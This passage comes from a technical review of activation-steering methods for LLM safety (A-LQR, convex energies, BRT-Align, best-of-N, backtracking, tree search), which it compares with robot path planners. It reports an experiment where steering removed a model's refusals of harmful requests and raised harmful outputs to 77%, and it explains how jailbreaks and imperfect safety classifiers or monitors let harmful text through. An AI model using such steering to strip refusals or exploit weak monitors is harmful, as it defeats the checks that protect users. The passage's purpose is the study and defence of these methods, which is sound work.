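LiSeCo corrects each layer separately. Cheng and Amo Alonso would have preferred the smallest set of corrections for all layers together, but the layers are nonlinear, so that problem can have false minima of its own. In the paper on local linearity, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) replace each layer with a linear approximation instead. Their method, A-LQR, uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool that minimises

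squared errors at every layer + squared size of every correction

with adjustable weights. For a linear system this cost has a single minimum, and a short calculation from the last layer back to the first finds it exactly.

Planning helps because later layers can amplify an early correction. Suppose an error of 1 enters a layer that doubles it, and we can correct it before and after that layer. Let the penalty be the squared final error plus the squares of the two corrections. Waiting until after the doubling gives a penalty of at least 2, and removing the whole error beforehand gives 1. The best plan subtracts 2/3 before the layer and 1/3 after it, which leaves an error of 1/3 and gives a penalty of about 0.67.

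The linear approximation has to work for activations other than those used to compute it. Skifstad and colleagues compared the derivatives of each layer in Gemma-2-2B at 50 different activations, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept. Skifstad and colleagues also derived a bound on the steering error, but it grows with the square of the distance from the average activations, so it is loose for unusual prompts.

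A-LQR was compared with a PID controller that reacts to the same measured error but doesn't plan ahead. The truthfulness score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the share that are informative.

| Model | Toxic text: unsteered | PID | A-LQR | Truthfulness score: unsteered | PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
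| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

A-LQR did better in every case, though its leads on Llama's truthfulness and the largest model's toxicity are within the variation between runs. Steering for truthfulness with A-LQR lowered the two Qwen models' general knowledge scores by about seven points, more than steering with the PID controller did. Reducing toxicity raised Gemma's perplexity from 9.0 to 12.3. A-LQR also uses a lot of memory, and its weights need tuning.

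A further experiment shows that when the target itself is wrong, steering can remove refusal without making a model comply. Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to stop models from refusing 104 harmful requests. Steering only the last token position cut Gemma-2-9B's refusals from 100% to zero, but only 14% of its responses were harmful, since most of the others neither refused nor gave what the request asked for. Steering every token position raised the harmful share to 77%.

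### Convex energies

A convex energy is less restrictive than a linear score, and each of its local minima is also a global one. A neural network is convex in its input if all its weights after the first layer are zero or positive and its activation functions are convex and never decrease, as with ReLU. An energy network like the one in ELS could be trained under these restrictions, and small enough gradient steps then could not settle in a false minimum.

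A convex energy can't represent an obstacle with safe states all around it. On the straight line between two points, a convex function is never higher than the larger of its values at those points, so if two good activations have low energy, every activation between them does too, including any harmful one. Paternain and colleagues avoid this limit by combining a convex attraction with separate obstacles, but they need to know the shapes of those obstacles.

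A convex energy can still fit labels that no linear energy could. Again, a is positive when a request appears harmful, and r is positive when the model is about to refuse. The energy (a − r)² is low when a and r agree and high when they don't, and it has no saddle. But if a jailbreak starts at a = 0.8 and r = −1, descent moves both to −0.1. The request then looks harmless and the model still complies, which is the same failure as with the energy −a·r.

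Holding *a* fixed and moving only *r* would correct this. From the same start, *r* would rise to 0.8 and the model would refuse, while it would answer a request with a negative *a*. The energy would have a single minimum for each request instead of one shared by all requests. This would work only if a model represents the harmfulness of a request and its own intention to refuse along directions that steering can change separately.

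## BRT-Align and sampling-based planners: searching without a gradient

A navigation function has a single minimum, but building one requires a complete map of the obstacles. Sampling-based planners instead try random positions and only need a test for whether each one is free of collisions. A safety classifier is such a test, so these planners should be easier to adapt to language models. BRT-Align, a steering method from 2025, replaces gradient steps with random sampling, but it leaves out most of what makes the robot planners work.

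The planners search a robot's configuration space, where each point specifies the position of every joint, so an arm with ten joints has a ten-dimensional space. Some planning programs always find a path if one exists and correctly report when none does. Barraquand, Kavraki and colleagues (1996), in *A Random Sampling Scheme for Path Planning*, estimated that such programs become useless in practice somewhere between three and five dimensions. Planners for more complicated robots therefore can't offer this guarantee.

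### Random walks out of a minimum

Barraquand and Latombe (1989), in *Robot Motion Planning*, kept the potential field and added a way out of its traps. Their planner works in simulation, before the robot moves:

1. It goes downhill until it reaches a local minimum.
2. If this is not the goal, it starts several random walks from there, each of random length. The walks ignore the potential and bounce off obstacles.
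3. From the end of each walk, it goes downhill again to another minimum.
4. It keeps only the minima that are lower than the old one and continues from the best of them. If there are none, it treats the old minimum as a dead end and tries another that it found earlier.

Unlike the noise in COLD and MuCoLa, these walks don't have to work against the gradient, so only the distance to the exit matters, not the height of the climb. A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. With steps of 0.1, drifting 3 units sideways takes roughly 900 steps, far enough to pass the end of the wider flat wall in the earlier example. Barraquand and Latombe could not know the width of a trap in advance, so they made the lengths of the walks random.

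The planner found paths for a ten-joint arm within a few minutes on a 1989 workstation, although a grid with 100 positions per joint would have had 10²⁰ cells. LaValle (2020) reports in *Randomized Potential Fields* that the approach later solved problems with up to 31 dimensions. Most people later abandoned it because they had to tune too many parameters for each problem.

It also had trouble with traps almost completely enclosed by obstacles. A random walk has only a tiny chance of finding a narrow exit, and the potential inside the trap guides the robot away from that exit. Barraquand and colleagues tried switching between several potentials, hoping each would have different traps, but this brought no significant improvement.

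### Roadmaps and trees

A probabilistic roadmap planner doesn't use a potential. Kavraki and Latombe (1997), in *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Robot Path Planning*, describe a planner that first draws random configurations and discards those in which the robot would hit something. It then tries to connect each remaining configuration to its neighbours with a straight line, checking points along the line for collisions, to build a network of safe routes. To answer a query, the planner connects the start and the goal to the network and looks for a route between them. It can reuse the network for any number of queries, as long as the obstacles don't move.

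The planner then adds nodes where the network is poorly connected by taking short random walks from existing nodes. It picks each starting node with a probability proportional to 1/(connections + 1), so it picks a node with no connections ten times as often as one with nine. For a simulated arm with 16 degrees of freedom, the planner took about 13 minutes to build a network of 4,700 nodes. It could then answer at least 90% of queries within 2.5 seconds each.

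Building a whole network is wasteful if the robot has to make only one journey. *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees* (LaValle, 1998) introduced a planner that grows a tree of reachable positions from the start. At each iteration, it picks a random target in the space, finds the tree's nearest node, and moves a short distance from that node toward the target. If the move causes no collision, its endpoint becomes a new node. The search ends when a node lands in the goal region.

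This rule makes the tree spread quickly into unexplored space. Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 100 and the tree has nodes at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. A random target lies beyond 10 about 90% of the time, and the planner then extends the tree outward from the last node. If it instead picked one of the 11 nodes and a direction at random, it would extend the tree outward less than 5% of the time. LaValle suggests choosing the goal as the target slightly more often than chance, but warns that too strong a preference would bring back the problems of a potential field.

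Neither method gets caught in a U-shaped obstacle, as Koren and Borenstein's robot did, because neither requires the path to go downhill. Both also keep a record of where they have been, so a failed attempt in one place uses up a sample but does not determine where the search goes next.

### What probabilistic completeness promises

All three planners are probabilistically complete, which means that the probability of finding a path approaches one as the number of samples grows, provided the problem is robustly feasible (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011, *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*). A problem is robustly feasible if some path to the goal keeps at least a fixed distance from every obstacle. If every path has to touch an obstacle, uniform sampling will practically never find one, however long it runs.

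Probabilistic completeness guarantees little about any finite running time. Barraquand and Latombe illustrate this with what they call the silliest planner imaginable, which wanders at random from the start until it reaches the goal and is also probabilistically complete. A sampling-based planner also normally cannot establish that no path exists. If it stops after a million samples without finding one, the problem may be impossible, or the planner may have needed another million.

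Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, give a proof for random trees that shows how many samples the guarantee requires. The proof uses a path of length L that stays at least δ from every obstacle, and assumes that the planner can move at least δ at a time. Balls of radius δ/5 lie along the path with their centres δ/5 apart, which requires m = 5L/δ balls after the start. Once the tree has a node in one ball, any random target in the next ball will extend the tree to it. If the whole space has volume 1 and each ball has volume p, the tree needs at most m/p samples on average to reach the goal.

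For a path of length 1 with a clearance of 0.25, there are 20 balls of radius 0.05. Their volume shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added:

| Dimensions | Volume of one ball | Upper bound on the average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0079 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 250 million |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 80 trillion |
| 1,536 | about 10⁻³⁵⁰¹ | about 10³⁵⁰² |

Real planners do far better than this bound, because the bound follows only one path and most problems have many. Barraquand and Latombe suggest that extra joints can even help by giving the robot more ways to reach the same place. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023), a review, compares planners on 24 problems. In its tests, a version of the random tree succeeded in every run on five of six reaching tasks for robots with 6 to 31 joints.

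Narrow passages take away this advantage, because every path has to go through the same small region. Kavraki and Latombe describe a free space made of two equal discs with a very small overlap. Almost every position has a clear line to about half of the space, but hardly any position in one disc has a clear line to a position in the other. Halving the clearance also multiplies their bound on the number of nodes by about 4 in two dimensions and by about 1,000 in ten.

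In one of their experiments, a rigid robot made of five links had to turn as it went through a gate 2.5 times as wide as the thinnest part of a link. The planner needed 20,000 nodes and an hour and a half. Doubling the gate's width cut the time to a few tens of minutes. More recent planners have the same difficulty. Of six problems with narrow passages, the best planners in the 2023 review solved three almost every time, and none of them got a snake-like robot through a twisted pipe. *A Novel Narrow Region Detector for Sampling-Based Planners' Efficiency* (2025) proposes finding the narrow regions first, because uniform samples rarely land in them.

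### How BRT-Align works

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduced BRT-Align. The name refers to the backward reachable tube, which in control theory is the set of states from which a system will eventually fail. In a language model, these states are the activations from which the model will go on to write harmful text.

A classifier gives the text written so far a probability c of being offensive, and the safety margin is 0.5 − c. BRT-Align trains a value function V to predict, from the activation at layer 20, the lowest margin that the text will reach from the current token on. If the margins at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the value at the first token should be −0.2, even though the finished text is just on the safe side. RE-Control's value function, in contrast, estimates an average final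 reward. In training, Karnik and Bansal use the rule

V(now) = (1 − γ) · margin(now) + γ · min(margin(now), V(next))

with γ = 0.99, which passes a warning back from each token to the one before. They call this version RL-BRT-Align. In a simpler version, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, V predicts only the margin of the finished text. On Qwen2-1.5B, the first version correctly flagged offensive responses after about 8 tokens on average and the second after about 14.

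The value function also determines when to steer. While V is above a threshold α, BRT-Align leaves the activation z unchanged. Otherwise, it draws random perturbations ε from a ball of radius R and adds the one with the highest V(z + ε). The model then generates its next token, and the check repeats.

BRT-Align runs a local random search and builds neither a tree nor a roadmap. It discards rejected perturbations without checking what the model would have written after them, and it never goes back to an earlier token. The completeness theorems for sampling-based planners therefore don't apply to it. With enough samples, it would come close to the highest value of V inside the ball, so a small false peak could not trap it. But it could still fail if every activation in the ball leads to harmful text, or if V is inaccurate for the activation it picks.

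### The comparison with RE-Control and SaP

Karnik and Bansal tested the methods on prompts that the unsteered models had answered offensively, so the safety rate without steering would have been zero. The table shows the share of responses that were safe after steering.

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | SAMPLE-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama2-7B | 19% | 48% | 71% | 73% |
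| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 67% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 61% | 67% |

BRT-Align was also faster. On Qwen2-1.5B, RL-BRT-Align took 0.79 seconds per response, compared with 1.56 for SaP and 3.03 for RE-Control, which made 80 gradient updates each time it steered. However, its responses were less closely related to the prompts. Coherence, measured as the similarity between prompt and response embeddings, was 0.47 for RL-BRT-Align and 0.56 for the other two methods.

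The experiment doesn't show that sampling escapes traps that stop gradient methods, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. RE-Control and BRT-Align each climb their own value function, SaP uses its own learned constraints, and these differed greatly in quality. When used to detect unsafe responses on Llama2-7B, SaP's constraints flagged more than 99% of safe responses as unsafe, and RE-Control's value function flagged almost nothing. RL-BRT-Align caught 98% of unsafe responses and passed 75% of safe ones.

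A poor detector can still have a useful gradient, since adding a constant to a value function changes which activations it flags but not its slope. RE-Control's results suggest a problem beyond a constant offset. Its safety rate on Qwen2-1.5B had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over five training runs, so much depended on which value function a run produced. The same was true of BRT-Align on Falcon-7B, where the same sampling method and radius gave a safety rate of 29% with one value function and 54% with the other, although the threshold α also differed. The 29% rate was no better than SaP's.

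Karnik and Bansal did not run gradient ascent and random sampling on the same value function with equal computing time, which would have been a fair test of the search. They also tuned BRT-Align and RE-Control for each model but left SaP at its default settings. For RE-Control on Qwen2-1.5B, the best step size was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

### How much a random direction can gain

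If V is roughly linear near an activation, a perturbation raises V in proportion to how far it moves the activation along the gradient. A gradient step is entirely in that direction. A random step in d dimensions has a component along the gradient that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d times the step's length. In Qwen2-1.5B's 1,536 dimensions, that is about 2.6% of the length.

Taking the best of several draws helps only a little. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so in 1,536 dimensions the best of 100 random directions gives about 2.5/√1536, or 6.4%, of the gain of an equally long gradient step. A million draws would raise the share only to about 12%, and reaching 50% would take more than 10⁹⁷ draws. Karnik and Bansal do not report how many perturbations they draw, but no feasible number would raise the share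 much.

Most of the random step is perpendicular to the gradient. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal chose a radius of 100, although the longest activation they measured at that layer had a length of 80. If they draw uniformly from the ball, almost every perturbation has a length very close to 100, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The best of 100 perturbations then moves the activation about 6.4 units along the gradient and almost 100 units perpendicular to it. A gradient step of length 6.4 would raise a linear V just as much. The random step also typically turns the activation by more than 50 degrees, which may well explain the loss of coherence.

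### When sampling can still win

The linear calculation assumes that the slope at the current activation helps predict the values farther away, which may not hold over a distance longer than the activation itself. In that case, the chance of finding a safe point depends on how much of the ball V scores as safe. If this is 5%, 100 draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one safe point, regardless of the number of dimensions. Sampling also works where V is flat at the current activation, as in the ReLU example for SaP.

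Local minima are harder. The energy (x² − 1)² + 0.3x from the discussion of ELS has a false minimum near 0.96 and a lower one near −1.04. A random jump of up to 2.5 in either direction from the false minimum lands at a lower energy about 16% of the time, so ten jumps have an 82% chance of success. But if we add the squares of 4,095 other variables to the energy, a random jump of length 2.5 changes x by only about 0.04 and raises the energy by about 6. Random jumps then have practically no chance of getting from one minimum to the other, even though the two are as far apart as before.

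Sampling in activation space is therefore most useful when safe regions are large. BRT-Align's results on Qwen2-1.5B suggest that they were, but V may not have been needed to choose among the perturbations. Qwen2-1.5B gave offensive responses to only 2% to 12% of the prompts in the three datasets. Karnik and Bansal tested steering on exactly those prompts, where almost any disturbance large enough to change the text could turn an offensive response into an inoffensive one. SEA's results without a safety term in its energy suggest the same. Testing a single random perturbation of length 100, chosen without V, would show how much of BRT-Align's success comes from the search.

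Across all prompts, the share of offensive responses from Qwen2-1.5B fell from 8.0% to 3.2% with RL-BRT-Align and to just under 7% with the other two methods. On gpt-oss-20b it fell only from 1.9% to 1.7%. The classifier that supplied the training labels also judged the results. Because it measures offensiveness, it could count polite instructions for a crime, or nonsense, as safe. In one example that Karnik and Bansal present as a success, Llama2-7B generates a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

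### Searching over texts

A roadmap has to connect two given configurations, but nobody knows how to choose words that take a language model from one given activation to another. A random tree doesn't have this problem because it can grow by simulation alone. Kleinbort and colleagues analyse a version that applies a random control to an existing node and adds the resulting state to the tree. A language model is also easy to run forward, so the closest equivalent is a tree of partial texts in which each branch adds a few tokens. Every candidate is then text the model has written normally, which avoids the unfamiliar activations that large perturbations produce.

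Repeated sampling of whole responses is probabilistically complete in the same weak sense as the robot planners. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model will eventually write any given response. But if every safe answer requires five tokens that each have a probability of 1%, sampling a safe answer takes ten billion attempts on average. A model that always picks the most probable token, or never picks unlikely ones, may never produce a safe answer.

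Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If each response is safe with probability p, a 95% chance of getting at least one safe response requires about 3/p attempts, or roughly 30 when p is 10% and 300 when p is 1%. The method therefore takes a lot of compute when a jailbreak has made safe responses rare. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, best-of-64 left many more harmful responses than SEA's gradient search did.

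Resampling generates one response at a time until a classifier accepts one. If the classifier is perfect and each response is safe with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose the classifier accepts every safe response but also accepts 5% of harmful ones. When half of the model's responses are safe, only about 5% of the accepted responses are harmful. When 1% are safe, 83% of the accepted responses are harmful, because the model generates 99 harmful responses for every safe one. The same classifier is therefore much less reliable under a strong attack that makes safe responses rare, and further resampling doesn't help.

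Backtracking returns to an earlier token when a monitor gives a warning, so the model doesn't have to finish bad responses. Suppose 10% of responses are safe, each response has 200 tokens, and the monitor flags every harmful response after 8 tokens, about as early as RL-BRT-Align did on average. Starting again after each warning takes about 270 tokens in total to get a safe response, compared with 2,000 for finishing every response before checking it. Backtracking also deals directly with trapping over a sequence of tokens, because it deletes the words that make the model likely to return to a harmful answer. However, it has to go back far enough to remove them. If the model opened by agreeing to a harmful request, deleting only the last sentence leaves that agreement in place.

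Particle methods generate several responses in parallel. Every few tokens, they score the partial texts, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. This moves computing time to promising openings, but it can remove good ones too early. For example, a safe answer that begins by naming the dangerous thing it will not explain could easily score badly at the first check. Suppose a method runs 16 texts and at each check keeps the best four and makes four copies of each. After two checks, all 16 may share a single opening. If no good response can follow from that opening, the search is trapped even though it never followed a gradient.

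Tree search compares several continuations at each point and can return to a branch it set aside. *Saffron-1* (2025) argues that existing versions are inefficient for safety because a reward model has to score each continuation separately. With 32 candidates at each of 200 tokens, one path would take 6,400 calls. The paper proposes a reward model that scores the possible next tokens together, which would reduce this to 200 calls.

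A search that uses less compute still depends on the score. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of methods for reasoning problems, warns that with an imperfect reward, additional search can make answers less accurate. The same should happen in safety, because a longer search has more chances to find a harmful response that the classifier rates highly. If one response in 1,000 is harmful but gets the top score, best-of-64 will select such a response about 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63%.
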